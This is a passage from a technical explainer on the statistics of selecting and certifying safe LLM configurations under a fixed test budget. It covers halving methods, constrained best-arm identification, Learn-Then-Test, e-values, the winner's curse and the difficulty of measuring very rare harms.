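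These losses matter so much because they appear in an exponent. If a proof understates the exponent by a factor of ten, the developer needs ten times as many tests to reach the same guaranteed error.

A bound above 1 is therefore not evidence for or against a method. Calculating the 1.5%, like the equal split's 6%, requires the true harm rates. The developer can instead simulate the planned schedule on several plausible sets of harm rates before running any tests. This takes only computing time and shows which schedules fail badly when many candidates have similar harm rates, though the real rates may not resemble any of the simulated ones.

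### Too many candidates for the budget

Sequential halving needs enough tests for the first round to be informative. For the 48 configurations that Abdulkadir searched, 3,200 tests spread over six rounds would give each configuration only 11 tests in the first round. With that budget, a developer who automatically generates thousands of system prompts could not test each one even once in the first round.

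One option is to test only a random subset of the configurations. A larger subset is more likely to contain a very good configuration, but leaves fewer tests per configuration to identify it. *Hyperband*, which Lisha Li, Kevin Jamieson and colleagues developed for tuning machine-learning models, avoids choosing a single subset size by running sequential halving several times, each with a different balance between the number of candidates and the tests per candidate. With 3,200 tests, for example, a developer could spend half on 64 random configurations, starting at about 4 tests each, and half on 8 others, starting at about 67 each. Half the budget would then go to whichever balance suits the problem better.

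Hwang and Park (2026), in *Box Thirding*, object that running separate subsets in this way makes poor use of the results from earlier ones. Their algorithm introduces candidates one by one and compares them in groups of three, called boxes. When a box is full:

- The configuration with the best measured score gets more tests and moves up a level.
- The middle one gets no more tests for now and waits for a comparison with other middle-ranked configurations.
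- The worst one drops out.

One third of the candidates at a level move up immediately. Another third wait, and a third of those move up after their next comparison, and so on. In total, 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2 of the candidates at each level move up, as in sequential halving, but the budget doesn't have to be set in advance. A developer can stop the algorithm at any time and take the best configuration at the highest level.

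Hwang and Park separate two ways the algorithm can fail. It may never properly consider a good configuration, or it may consider one and then prefer a worse one. For N candidates, of which G are within ε/2 of the best, they bound the first risk by about e^(−cTG/N) and the second by about e^(−cTε²/N), where c stands for unspecified constants. Their main theorem combines the two bounds by taking the larger exponent. That appears to be a slip, because the sum of two risks shrinks only as fast as the slower one. The proof therefore supports the smaller exponent, which is usually the second when ε is small.

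Yes-or-no labels are especially difficult for Box Thirding because each new candidate starts with a single test. If three configurations each have a harm rate of 30%, all three replies will be harmless about a third of the time, and the algorithm then has to break the tie arbitrarily. A developer could reduce the problem by treating a batch of 20 prompts as one test and using the share of harmful replies as the score, but would then have to consider fewer candidates.

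If the budget is known and covers every candidate, halving is still a better choice than Box Thirding. In Hwang and Park's simulations with 128 candidates and 896 tests, the average shortfall from the best score was 0.049 for Box Thirding and 0.045 for a version of halving that spends slightly more on the early rounds. In that version, the tests per survivor grow by a factor of 1.7 each round instead of 2. This removes a logarithm from the worst-case bound, but it does worse in the running example. Each finalist would get about 308 tests in the last round instead of 400, and the risk in the final would rise from 1.6% to 3%.

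### The price of not knowing the gaps

The best schedule depends on the unknown gaps between the best configuration and its rivals. If only one rival is close, most of the tests should go to those two configurations, but if ten are close, the tests must be spread more widely. If early estimates of the gaps are wrong, a fixed-confidence method can keep testing, but with a fixed budget, tests already used on the wrong configurations cannot be replaced.

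Carpentier and Locatelli measured this disadvantage with H, the sum of 1/Δ² over all configurations except the best. H is 900 in the running example. A method that is given H can achieve an error that shrinks roughly like e^(−T/H), ignoring constants. Carpentier and Locatelli proved that no method can do this on every problem without being given H, contrary to what many researchers expected. For every such method, there is a problem on which the error shrinks no faster than about e^(−T/(H ln K)), so the number of tests needed can increase by a factor that grows like ln K. Successive rejects already achieves this rate, so no method can improve on its worst case, apart from constants.

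The theorem describes what happens as the number of candidates grows, and it provides little information about 16 configurations. Its exponent contains a constant of 400, and its conditions would require about 145,000 tests. Degenne (2023) notes in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* that the proof covers only methods that end by choosing the configuration with the best measured average, which successive rejects does not always do. Degenne proved a similar result for all methods, but for normally distributed scores it has an effect only with more than about 380 billion candidates.

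### Qin's two questions

These results concern the worst problem for each method, but a developer might hope for a method that does as well as possible on every problem. For most sensible methods, the error eventually shrinks like e^(−rT), where T is the number of tests and r is the *rate*. If one method has half the rate of another, it needs twice as many tests to reach the same very small error.

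Qin asked whether each problem has a best possible rate that a single method achieves on all problems, as Track-and-Stop does for fixed confidence. Qin pointed out that two natural guesses for this rate are not correct in general: the fixed-confidence formula and the best rate for a division of tests set in advance. Qin also asked whether any method other than the equal split does at least as well as it on every problem.

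### Two configurations

When only two configurations remain, adaptive testing has almost no advantage over a fixed split. If scores are normally distributed with known variances, no method, adaptive or not, can do better than dividing the tests in proportion to the two standard deviations.

With yes-or-no labels, the ideal division depends on the unknown harm rates. Degenne proved that no single method matches the ideal division on every such problem. However, the proof uses probabilities of around one in a billion, and in ordinary cases the loss from not using the ideal division can be tiny. For harm rates of 10% and 15%, the ideal division gives 51.5% of the tests to the 15% configuration. The probability of a wrong choice then falls exponentially with the number of tests, at a rate less than 0.1% higher than with an equal split.

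Wang, Ariu and Proutiere (2023), in *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing*, answered Qin's question about the equal split for two candidates with yes-or-no test results. They showed that any method with a better rate than the equal split on one problem must have a worse rate on another. A method that is never worse must divide its tests almost equally whenever the two candidates are almost equally good, and this requirement alone prevents it from beating the equal split on any problem. A developer comparing a current configuration with one proposed replacement can therefore divide the tests equally between them.

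### Three or more configurations

With three or more candidates, a method can drop one and give its tests to the others, but neither of the standard algorithms is guaranteed to improve on the equal split for every problem. Wang and colleagues found that with harm rates of 50%, 70% and 70%, successive rejects needs about 1% more tests than the equal split to reach the same very small error.

The disadvantage can be larger with more candidates. Suppose there are 16 configurations with normally distributed scores and the 15 inferior ones are all equally bad. Successive rejects makes its first cut after 69 tests of each configuration, when one very unlucky run of results can remove the best one. The equal split gives each configuration 200 tests before any decision. In the limit of very small errors, the error probability of successive rejects falls at only about 65% of the equal split's exponential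 rate on this problem.

In *Admissibility of Completely Randomized Trials*, Imbens, Qin and Wager (2025) proved that for three or more candidates with normally distributed scores of equal variance, some elimination methods have a better rate than the equal split on every problem with a unique best candidate. The simplest one uses just over half of the budget to test all the candidates, drops the worst, and divides the rest of the budget among the others. The large first batch makes the method less likely to drop the best candidate by mistake.

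For 16 configurations, the gain from that version is negligible, because dropping one configuration lets the developer give each of the others only about 206 tests instead of 200. But the same theorem allows larger cuts. To keep m candidates after the first batch, the developer must spend more than 1/2 + 1/(2m) of the budget on that batch. Keeping four requires just over 62.5%, or about 2,000 tests. The remaining four then get about 300 more tests each, for a total of about 425, and the chance of a wrong choice in the running example falls from 6% to about 1.4%.

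This plan needs only one pause, which makes it attractive when people do the testing. It is less accurate here than successive rejects or pooled halving, but unlike them, it is guaranteed to do no worse than the equal split in the limit of large budgets. The guarantee also assumes normally distributed scores, which yes-or-no labels are not. Imbens and colleagues also simulated charity donations, where 98% of the outcomes were zero, and their method still did about as well as the equal split with small samples and better with large ones.

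### Why no method can match the best fixed division

The usual benchmark for these methods is the *static oracle*, an imaginary tester who knows every configuration's true harm rate and divides the tests in the best possible proportions from the start. The oracle still has to run the tests and choose the configuration with the lowest measured rate. Its only advantage is that it doesn't need to use any tests to work out the proportions.

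Degenne showed that the equal split always has at least 1/K of the oracle's rate. For some questions, such as whether any of the K configurations is worse than a set limit, no method can guarantee more. If exactly one configuration is worse than the limit, the oracle uses nearly all its tests on that one, but a real tester cannot know which one it is.

Goldberger proved that no method for choosing the best of three or more configurations can match the oracle on every problem. For any method, there is a problem on which its rate is at most 1/(1 + ln(K)/8) of the oracle's, where K is the number of configurations. For 16 configurations, this limit is about 74%. A sharper formula in the proof lowers it to about 48%, and gives about 85% for three configurations.

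The proof uses a baseline problem and several variants of it. In the baseline, the top two configurations are close together, and each of the others is far worse than the one ranked above it. In one variant, the top two swap places. In each of the others, a different poor configuration becomes the best.

The errors that matter occur in unlucky runs, when results from a variant look like results from the baseline. The results of such a run don't show which variant produced them, so the method has to divide the tests the same way for all variants. To match the oracle when the top two configurations swap places, it must give those two essentially the whole budget. To match the oracle when configuration j becomes the best, it must give configuration j a share of at least 1/(1 + √(j − 1))². For 16 configurations, these requirements add up to about 210% of the budget. No method can meet more than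 1/2.1 of every requirement at once, which gives the 48% figure.

This settles Qin's question about a best possible rate. Such a rate would have to be at least as good as the oracle's on every problem, because the oracle's division is a possible method on each one, and no single method achieves that. But the problems in the proof are unusual, because each poor configuration's gap is an enormous multiple of the one before. A set of 16 system prompts is unlikely to have gaps like these. The result does not show that halving loses half of its efficiency in practice, and a developer has little reason to reject a method because it does worse than the oracle on some problems.

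### Compatibility with the result on fixed confidence

Goldberger's result may seem to conflict with the proof by Balagopalan and colleagues that choosing with a fixed budget is no harder, up to logarithmic factors, than choosing with fixed confidence. Their proof converts a fixed-confidence method into a fixed-budget one by dividing the budget equally among several runs of the method. The first run uses an extremely strict error limit, and each later run uses a looser one. The developer accepts the answer from the first run that finishes within its share of the tests. If none finishes, the developer chooses arbitrarily.

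The two results are compatible because they measure performance at different levels of precision. Goldberger's result rules out matching the oracle's rate exactly and shows a shortfall of a factor of about 2.1 for 16 configurations. Balagopalan and colleagues ignore logarithmic factors, which can be much larger. With 3,200 tests and 16 configurations, their error bound includes a logarithmic factor of about 30. They also state that they do not claim any fixed-budget method has the best rate on every problem.

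In the running example, the conversion with the recommended setting would divide the 3,200 tests into seven runs of about 457. The proven fixed-confidence methods need thousands of tests even with a loose error limit, so almost certainly no run would finish and the developer would be left with an arbitrary configuration. In Balagopalan and colleagues' own experiments with 32 candidates, the conversion beat sequential halving at larger budgets but lost to it at 1,000 tests. It lost partly because each run starts without the results of the earlier ones.

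## Theory: setting a safety limit and checking the winner

All the methods so far look for the configuration with the lowest harm rate. A configuration that refuses every request has a harm rate of zero, so it would win despite being useless. The developer must therefore also measure *usefulness*, for example as the share of ordinary, harmless requests that get a helpful answer.

### Refusing more or judging better

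A system prompt can lower the harm rate by helping the model tell unsafe requests from safe ones, or simply by making it refuse more requests of both kinds. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates these effects. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, F the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then

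discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

A model with a higher d′ is better at telling the requests apart. A model with a lower c is more willing to refuse.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured the criterion and discriminability in 13 models. They wrote eight kinds of system prompt, including some that prioritized answering and some that prioritized refusing, each at three levels of clarity. The kind of prompt explained about 29% of the variation in the criterion that remained after setting aside the other factors, but only 8% for discriminability. Clearer instructions also made the models refuse more but had no significant effect on discriminability.

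The average criterion was 0.55 under the answering prompts and 0.30 under the refusing ones. At a typical d′ of 2.4, that shift raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe requests from about 4% to 7%. A developer who compared only harm rates would see the improvement but not the additional refusals of safe requests.

The study has some weak points. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled the replies, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 69% of 105 sampled replies. Three of the 13 models received at most 30 requests per prompt. The analysis also counts only outright refusals, so a prompt that replaced dangerous answers with safe partial help would not count as an improvement. Gupta and Tanwisuth did not test filters, which use a second model and may improve the system's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in a way that a system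 prompt cannot.

### Three ways to weigh harm against usefulness

Suppose the 16 configurations in the running example also differ in usefulness:

| Configuration | Harm rate | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% |
| B | 15% | 85% |
| C | 20% | 88% |
| D | 20% | 80% |
| The other twelve | 30% | 80% |

The developer could compute a *weighted score*, usefulness minus w times the harm rate, where w is the number of points of usefulness the developer would give up to avoid one point of harm. A wins if w is above 5, B if w is between 0.6 and 5, and C if w is below 0.6. *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation* (Zhang, Fiez and colleagues, 2025) remarks that such weights are usually hard to set in advance. A weighted score can also exclude a sensible compromise. A configuration with a harm rate of 18% and a usefulness of 86% would be safer than C and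 more useful than B, but it would not win at any value of w.

A *Pareto set* can be found without assigning weights to the two measures. It contains every configuration that no other beats on one measure while at least matching it on the other. Here it consists of A, B and C, because B is safer and more useful than every configuration except A and C. The developer still has to choose among the three after using tests to find them all.

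The remaining option is to set a limit on the harm rate and choose the most useful configuration under it. With a limit of 18%, the developer chooses B, and with 12%, A. With 5%, no configuration qualifies, and a developer who only ranked the candidates would not learn this. The drawback is that a configuration just under the limit counts as no worse than one far below it. Even so, a limit is easier to defend than a weight, and the developer can run further tests to check that the chosen configuration's harm rate is under it.

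### Dropping a candidate by the cheaper proof

Finding the most useful configuration within a safety limit is called *constrained best-arm identification*. In *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, Cai and Kandasamy (2025) study the version in which usefulness and safety need separate tests. This suits language models, which developers can test for harm with hostile prompts and for usefulness with ordinary ones. At each step, the developer chooses a configuration and the kind of test to run on it.

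Every configuration except the winner has to be ruled out, but one reason is enough. The 1/g² rule applies again, where g is the distance from the limit if the developer wants to prove a configuration unsafe, or from the winner's usefulness if the aim is to prove it less useful. With a limit of 18%, B is the right answer, and the costs are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Configuration | Cost of proving it unsafe | Cost of proving it less useful than B | Cheaper proof |
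|---|---|---|---|
| A | impossible, it is safe | 16 | 16 |
| C | 2,500 | impossible, it is more useful | 2,500 |
| D | 2,500 | 400 | 400 |
| Each of the other twelve | 69 | 400 | 69 |

The developer must prove that B is under the limit, which takes about 1,110 tests, and that it is more useful than A, the only other safe configuration, which takes 16. The total for all 16 configurations is about 4,900 tests. Over half of these go to C, which is useful and only slightly too harmful. Settling which configurations were safe before comparing their usefulness would take about 7,100 tests, mostly because D is so close to the limit. Starting with usefulness would take about 11,000, because the developer would have to rank twelve configurations that a few hostile prompts could have ruled out.

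The developer does not know in advance which proof will take fewer tests. Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm, which builds on LUCB, tests the usefulness of the two configurations most likely to be the most useful, and runs a safety test on each one that it has not yet cleared. It drops a configuration as soon as either the usefulness or the safety results are sufficient to rule it out. They proved that every method with a guaranteed error limit needs at least a constant multiple of the total number of tests defined above. Their algorithm matches this lower bound, up to constant and logarithmic factors, as the permitted error goes to zero.

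When several categories of harm each have their own limit, a configuration must pass in every category to be proven safe, so a single violation is enough to prove it unsafe. The algorithm therefore tests the category that looks most likely to exceed its limit. In a simulation with five candidates and three constraints, where different candidates failed for different reasons, checking safety first took 4.0 times as many tests as the algorithm, and checking performance first took 3.5 times as many. But when every rival was clearly unsafe, checking safety first took 58% as many tests as the algorithm.

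In *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, Bian and Tan (2025) study the case where every test returns both scores. A developer could do this by having a judge rate each reply for harm and usefulness, but replies to hostile prompts give little information about how useful the system is to ordinary customers.

### A limit with a fixed budget

*Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits* (Mukherjee and Moharir, 2026) adapts successive rejects to this problem. In its model, each configuration has several attributes, which could be its usefulness and its harmlessness in each category. A configuration is acceptable if every attribute has a true average above a common threshold. The best one is the acceptable configuration with the highest average over all attributes, so usefulness is only part of the score.

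Their algorithm, Feasibility Constrained Successive Rejects, sets aside part of the budget as a reserve. In each round it does the following for every surviving configuration:

1. It divides some tests equally among the attributes.
2. It gives further tests to whichever attribute is hardest to place above or below the threshold.
3. If an attribute appears to fail, it draws on the reserve and keeps testing that attribute until it appears to pass or the reserve runs out.

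The algorithm then drops the configuration with the lowest score. The score is the overall average if every attribute appears to pass, and the worst attribute's average otherwise. A configuration that appears to fail therefore always ranks below one that appears to pass.

The third step keeps a good configuration from dropping out after a few unlucky results. It also gives a bad one repeated chances to look acceptable, because the extra tests stop as soon as it does. The measured harm rate of the final choice is therefore biased downwards.

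Mukherjee and Moharir proved that the error falls exponentially with the budget, and that no method can improve the rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For 16 configurations with two attributes and half the budget in reserve, the guarantee applies only above 4,096 tests, and the error bound multiplies the exponential by 768. A developer with 3,200 tests could use the algorithm, but its error bound would not apply.

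### What a run without failures proves

Whichever method the developer uses to choose a configuration, they may also want to state that its harm rate is under the limit. The simplest evidence is a run of tests with no harmful output. If the true harm rate is p, the chance that n independent tests are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a harm rate of 5%, this chance is 5.1% after 58 tests and 4.8% after 59. So after 59 tests without a failure, the developer can state with 95% confidence that the harm rate is under 5%.

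The general formula comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms:

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper limit on the harm rate after n tests without a failure is p ≈ 3/n. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. For 59 tests it gives 5.1%, compared with the exact figure of 4.95%. For 200 tests it gives 1.5%.

Allowing one harmful output raises the number of tests required from 59 to 93, and allowing two raises it to 124. A configuration also needs a harm rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. One with a true harm rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of completing 59 tests without a harmful output.

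The calculation assumes independent draws, so 59 rewordings of the same trick certify very little.

### Learn-Then-Test

With 16 candidates, the developer has 16 chances to certify an unsafe configuration by luck. *Learn-Then-Test*, a framework by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, treats the problem as one of testing many hypotheses at once. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, describe it in these steps:

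1. For each configuration, assume that its harm rate is above the limit.
2. Compute a *p-value*, which for yes-or-no labels is the chance of seeing so few harmful outputs if the harm rate were exactly at the limit.
3. Certify the configurations whose p-values are small enough to keep the chance of even one false certificate below 5%.
4. Deploy any certified configuration, such as the most useful one.

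The simplest rule for the third step is the *Bonferroni correction*, an application of the union bound. It divides the 5% by the number of candidates, so each of 16 configurations needs a p-value of at most 0.3125%. Since 0.95¹¹³ is just below 0.3125%, a configuration with no failures now needs 113 tests to pass instead of 59. Testing all 16 this way would take 1,808 of the developer's 3,200 tests. With 200 tests each, a configuration could produce at most 2 harmful outputs and still pass, compared with 4 if it were the only candidate.

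In the fourth step, the developer can choose any certified configuration, even using the same data, because the 95% confidence covers the whole certified set at once. This is an advantage over ranking by harm rate, because a configuration that refuses everything will pass but is then compared with the others on usefulness. Some versions of the framework instead control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of certified configurations that are actually over the limit. These versions certify more candidates but don't give the same assurance about the one the developer picks.

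If the developer can rank the candidates beforehand, *fixed-sequence testing* avoids the correction. It tests the configurations in order, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first one that fails. A false certificate can occur only if the first configuration in the order that is truly over the limit passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. A filter with an adjustable threshold has a natural order, from strictest to loosest. The developer can rescore the same stored replies at each threshold, stop at the first failure, and deploy the loosest setting that passed. For other configurations, the order has to come from separate data or prior judgement. If the order is poor, the guarantee still holds, but the procedure may stop before it reaches any good candidate.

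*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to system prompts and other instructions. In its example, a company combines 5 instructions with 5 sample exchanges to make 25 candidates. The company wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of replies score below 0.05 for toxicity. It certifies the candidates that meet this condition and deploys the one with the highest average helpfulness. If each reply over 0.05 counts as a failure, the condition becomes a harm-rate limit of 7.5%. With no failures, a single candidate would need 39 tests to be certified, and each of 25 candidates would need 80 after a Bonferroni correction.

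Zollo and colleagues also bound other measures, including CVaR (the average over the worst cases) and differences between groups of users. Some of their guarantees hold even when test prompts and deployment prompts come from different distributions.

### Betting on safety

Like an ordinary confidence interval, a p-value is valid only if the number of tests is fixed in advance. Suppose a developer plans 59 tests, sees one harmful output, and continues to 93 tests because a 93-test plan allows one failure. A configuration with a harm rate of exactly 5% would then pass 7.5% of the time.

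*E-values* remove this restriction. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets before every test that the configuration's harm rate is under the limit α. If L is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, each test multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + μ(α − L)

where μ, the stake, is between 0 and 1/(1 − α). If the true harm rate is α or higher, this factor averages at most 1, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. The developer can check the wealth after every test and certify the configuration whenever it reaches 20.

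With a limit of 5% and the largest possible stake, each harmless output multiplies the wealth by 1/0.95. After 59 of them the wealth is 20.6, so the gambler needs the same 59 tests as before, but a single harmful output reduces the wealth to zero. With a stake of 0.5, the gambler needs 122 tests if every output is harmless, and about 26 more harmless outputs to make up for each harmful one. For 16 candidates with a Bonferroni correction, the wealth must reach 320, which takes 113 harmless outputs at the largest stake and 234 at a stake of 0.5.

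*Adaptive Learn-Then-Test* usually tests the uncertified configuration with the most wealth so far, but sometimes it picks one at random. Farzaneh and Simeone tried it on 20 configurations of a scheduler for wireless networks. With a Bonferroni correction, the adaptive version took about 335 rounds to find half as many reliable configurations as random testing found in 2,000.

For a language model, this rule may first certify the configuration that refuses the most requests, because wealth grows fastest for the configurations with the lowest harm rates. The guarantee holds for any rule for choosing the next test, so a developer could instead prioritize the configurations that look most useful and abandon those whose wealth keeps falling.

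### The winner's curse

A developer who picks the configuration with the lowest measured harm rate and reports that rate will usually understate the true one. Suppose 16 configurations all have a true harm rate of 10% and get 200 tests each. The standard error of each measured rate is then 2.1 percentage points. The lowest of 16 normally distributed results is on average 1.77 standard errors below the mean, so the winner's measured harm rate will be about 6% on average.

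Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. An ordinary 95% interval around the winner's result does not correct it. In this example, the whole interval is below the true 10% about 60% of the time. More candidates make the bias worse. With 48, the winner would appear at about 5.3%.

The choice does no damage here because all the configurations are equally safe, but the reported number is wrong. The bias is largest when the candidates are close together and small when one is far better than the rest. It also affects adaptive methods that pool results from several rounds.

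### Holding back tests for the winner

The standard remedy is to keep part of the budget for fresh tests of the winner alone. The earlier results decide which configuration to check, and only the new ones count towards its harm rate. Because there is one hypothesis to test, 59 tests without a failure are again enough for a 5% limit. If the winner fails, the developer cannot move on to the runner-up at the same 5% error probability, unless the plan fixed that order and required both to pass. A plan that allows two separate attempts can give each a 2.5% error probability, and each then requires 72 tests without a failure.

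The size of this reserve depends on how far the winner is expected to be below the limit. For a true harm rate p and a limit α, the number of fresh tests that gives a 90% chance of passing at 95% confidence is approximately

n = [(1.645√(α(1 − α)) + 1.28√(p(1 − p))) / (α − p)]²

If the winner has a harm rate of 10%, this comes to about 110 tests for a limit of 20%, 380 for 15%, and 1,400 for 12.5%. Holding back 380 of the 3,200 tests in the running example makes the selection only slightly less reliable. With sequential halving, each finalist would get about 350 tests in the last round instead of 400, and the chance that the 15% configuration beats the 10% one would rise from 1.6% to 2.2%. For a limit of 12.5%, the check would use more than two fifths of the budget.

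Zhang and colleagues' design has the same two phases. A version of sequential halving selects a candidate, and a validation test then compares it with the current version on every metric. The developer sets the size of each phase, and Zhang and colleagues do not work out the best division of the budget. One of their simulations used 500 tests for exploration and 100 for validation. Their algorithm takes the validation size into account when it selects a candidate, because a noisy candidate is harder to confirm in a short test.

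Zhang and colleagues also show how validation can favour the wrong candidate. In an example with 100 validation tests, one candidate is moderately better than the current version on both metrics. A second is much better on one metric but slightly worse on the other, where its scores are very noisy. The second candidate passes both checks 30% of the time, and the first only 19%. To avoid this, they judge each candidate by the metric it is least likely to pass, which favours the first by 44% to 30%. A developer who checks a new system prompt for both usefulness and harm could have the same problem if the harm scores are noisy.

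Li, Jun and colleagues (2026) avoid a separate validation phase by counting all the test results towards the final verdict. Their algorithm, Halve-Then-Greedy, is designed to finish with strong evidence that some candidate beats a target, whether or not it is the best one. It uses up to a third of the budget on a first batch of tests split equally among the candidates, and up to another third on further rounds of halving. Each remaining test goes to whichever candidate currently has the strongest evidence of beating the target. The verdict is a Bayesian probability that depends on an assumed normal distribution of the candidates' true averages. If that assumption is too optimistic, the probability will be too high.

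E-values let the developer reuse the selection tests without such an assumption. In the running example, the winner has 750 tests after sequential halving with all results pooled. With the best possible stake and the required wealth of 320, those tests alone would certify a 10% configuration as under 15% in roughly 80% of runs. That saves the 380 fresh tests, which would succeed 90% of the time, but the developer would not know the best stake beforehand.

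Reusing the tests is not valid if the developer wrote or revised the configurations after seeing how they did on the same prompts. For example, a system prompt that names the exact tricks in the test set will do well on that set but may fail on others. A developer who has done this needs to test the winner again, on new prompts.

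## Theory: harms too rare to appear in the tests

The running example has harm rates of 10 to 30%, so the developer sees many harmful outputs. Suppose every rate were a hundred times lower: 0.1% for the safest configuration, 0.15% for the runner-up, 0.2% for two others and 0.3% for the remaining twelve. With 3,200 tests and sequential halving, each configuration still gets 50 tests in the first round.

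In 50 tests, a configuration with a harm rate of 0.3% produces no harmful output 86% of the time, and the safest one 95% of the time. On average, 14 of the 16 configurations show no harm, and the round's 800 tests yield about two harmful outputs. Halving must still drop eight configurations, so it drops the two or so that produced harmful outputs and about six of the 14 that tied. If the software breaks the tie at random, the safest configuration is dropped about 45% of the time, compared with 0.03% in the original example. If the software keeps the tied configurations that come first in the file, the outcome depends mostly on the order in which the developer listed them.

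The later rounds have the same problem. Halving picks the safest configuration in roughly 14% of runs and the equal split does so in about 9%, compared with 6% for a blind guess.

Variance-based allocation can make things worse. The method of Lalitha and colleagues starts each round with the same small number of tests for each configuration, about 13 at their setting, and then favours the configurations with the highest estimated variance. The estimate is deliberately high, but it is a multiple of the measured variance, so it is zero whenever all of a configuration's scores are the same. If any configuration failed in the opening tests, it would get all the remaining tests in that round.

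A short test with no harmful outputs is weak evidence that harm is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures evidence by how much more likely a result is under one harm rate than under another. Fifty harmless outputs are only 1.1 times as likely at a rate of 0.1% as at 0.3%, whereas exactly one harmful output in 50 is 2.7 times as likely at the higher rate. Larger test sets can also miss rare harms. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of producing no harmful outputs on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used collection.

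### Guarantees that hold but do not help

The published bound for sequential halving still holds, because yes-or-no scores lie between 0 and 1 however rare the harm is. But the hardness measure H₂, which depends on the squares of the gaps, rises from 800 to 8 million. At 3,200 tests the bound on the error probability is about 12, and it falls to 5% only at about 1.4 billion tests.

A Hoeffding race also keeps its guarantee, and it fails in a less harmful way. As in the original example, 3,200 tests are too few for it to drop any configurations, so it returns all 16 as indistinguishable, which describes the data fairly. Halving always returns a single winner, and its output doesn't show that the winner was chosen by tie-breaking.

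### How the number of tests grows

In the original example, 400 tests of each finalist left a 1.6% chance of preferring the configuration with a 15% rate of harmful outputs to the one with a 10% rate. Distinguishing rates of 0.1% and 0.15% equally reliably takes about 46,000 tests of each configuration. The safest configuration would then produce about 46 harmful outputs instead of 40, and the runner-up about 69 instead of 60. The developer needs roughly as many harmful outputs as before, but each one takes a hundred times as many tests to find.

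To derive the general rule, let the safest configuration have harm rate p and its rival (1 + r)p, so that the gap is rp. When harm rates are small, the variance of each score is close to the harm rate itself. The number of tests needed is proportional to the sum of the two variances divided by the squared gap:

(p + (1 + r)p) / (rp)² = (2 + r) / (r²p)

For a fixed relative difference r, this ratio grows as 1/p, where p is the harm rate. *Covariance Adaptive Best Arm Identification* (2023) gives the same ratio, multiplied by a logarithm, for the number of tests an elimination method needs when it uses empirical Bernstein intervals. Hoeffding's interval replaces each variance with 1/4, which removes the p from the numerator, so the number of tests grows as 1/(r²p²).

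Bounds based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence d behave like the variance-aware ones. When both rates are small,

d(p, q) ≈ p ln(p/q) + q − p

*The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (Garivier and Cappé, 2011) gives this expression as the divergence for Poisson distributions, which describe counts of rare events. Dividing p and q by 100 divides the whole expression by 100, so each test yields a hundredth of the evidence. Hoeffding's bound in effect replaces d with 2(p − q)², which by Pinsker's inequality is never larger than d. For rates of 10% and 15%, d is about twice as large as 2(p − q)², but for rates of 0.1% and 0.15% it is about 190 times as large.

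| Tests needed in total, for at most a 5% chance of error | Original rates | Rates divided by 100 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding race | 30,900 | 309 million | 10,000 times |
| Empirical Bernstein race | 30,000 | 3.3 million | 110 times |
| Race with the pairwise rule | 10,100 | 1.5 million | 150 times |
| Lower bound for any method | 1,280 | about 150,000 | 116 times |

The first two rows still assume 200 looks at the data, with larger batches between looks. The last two configurations alone would take about 94 million tests each in the Hoeffding race. The pairwise rule does slightly worse than the simple scaling predicts because its threshold rises with the number of tests.

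Empirical Bernstein intervals do well only once the sample is large. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, point out that with zero variance, a variance-aware interval narrows in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. However, *Tighter Confidence Intervals for Rating Systems* (2019) warns that the correction for an uncertain variance dominates in small samples. The effect is easy to see after a run of harmless outputs, using the version of the inequality in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025):

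| Harmless tests in a row | 95% upper limit, Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Kullback–Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17% | 18% | 5.8% |
| 3,000 | 2.2% | 0.29% | 0.10% |

For a run without failures, the Kullback–Leibler limit equals the exact limit behind the rule of three, so a developer using yes-or-no labels has little reason to use either of the other limits. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an algorithm for two candidates, KL-LUCB, that tests both equally and stops when their Kullback–Leibler intervals no longer overlap.

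Sequential halving would need about 370,000 tests to bring its error back to 1.5%. These would cost a few thousand dollars at the prices Zhou and colleagues reported for single graded replies, but close to $700,000 at the Hugging Face figure for agent runs. Kaur calculates that a somewhat easier task, detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability, takes about 3,679 prompts per configuration. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

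### Rare rewards

The most direct theoretical treatment of rare events comes from online advertising. An advertiser wants the advertisement that earns the most per viewing, but perhaps only one viewer in a thousand clicks, and few of those buy anything. Bhattacharjee and colleagues model this with a small number γ, such as 0.01, and a *rarity index* α for each advertisement, or *arm*. Testing an arm almost always yields nothing, but with a probability proportional to γ^α it yields an amount proportional to γ^(−α).

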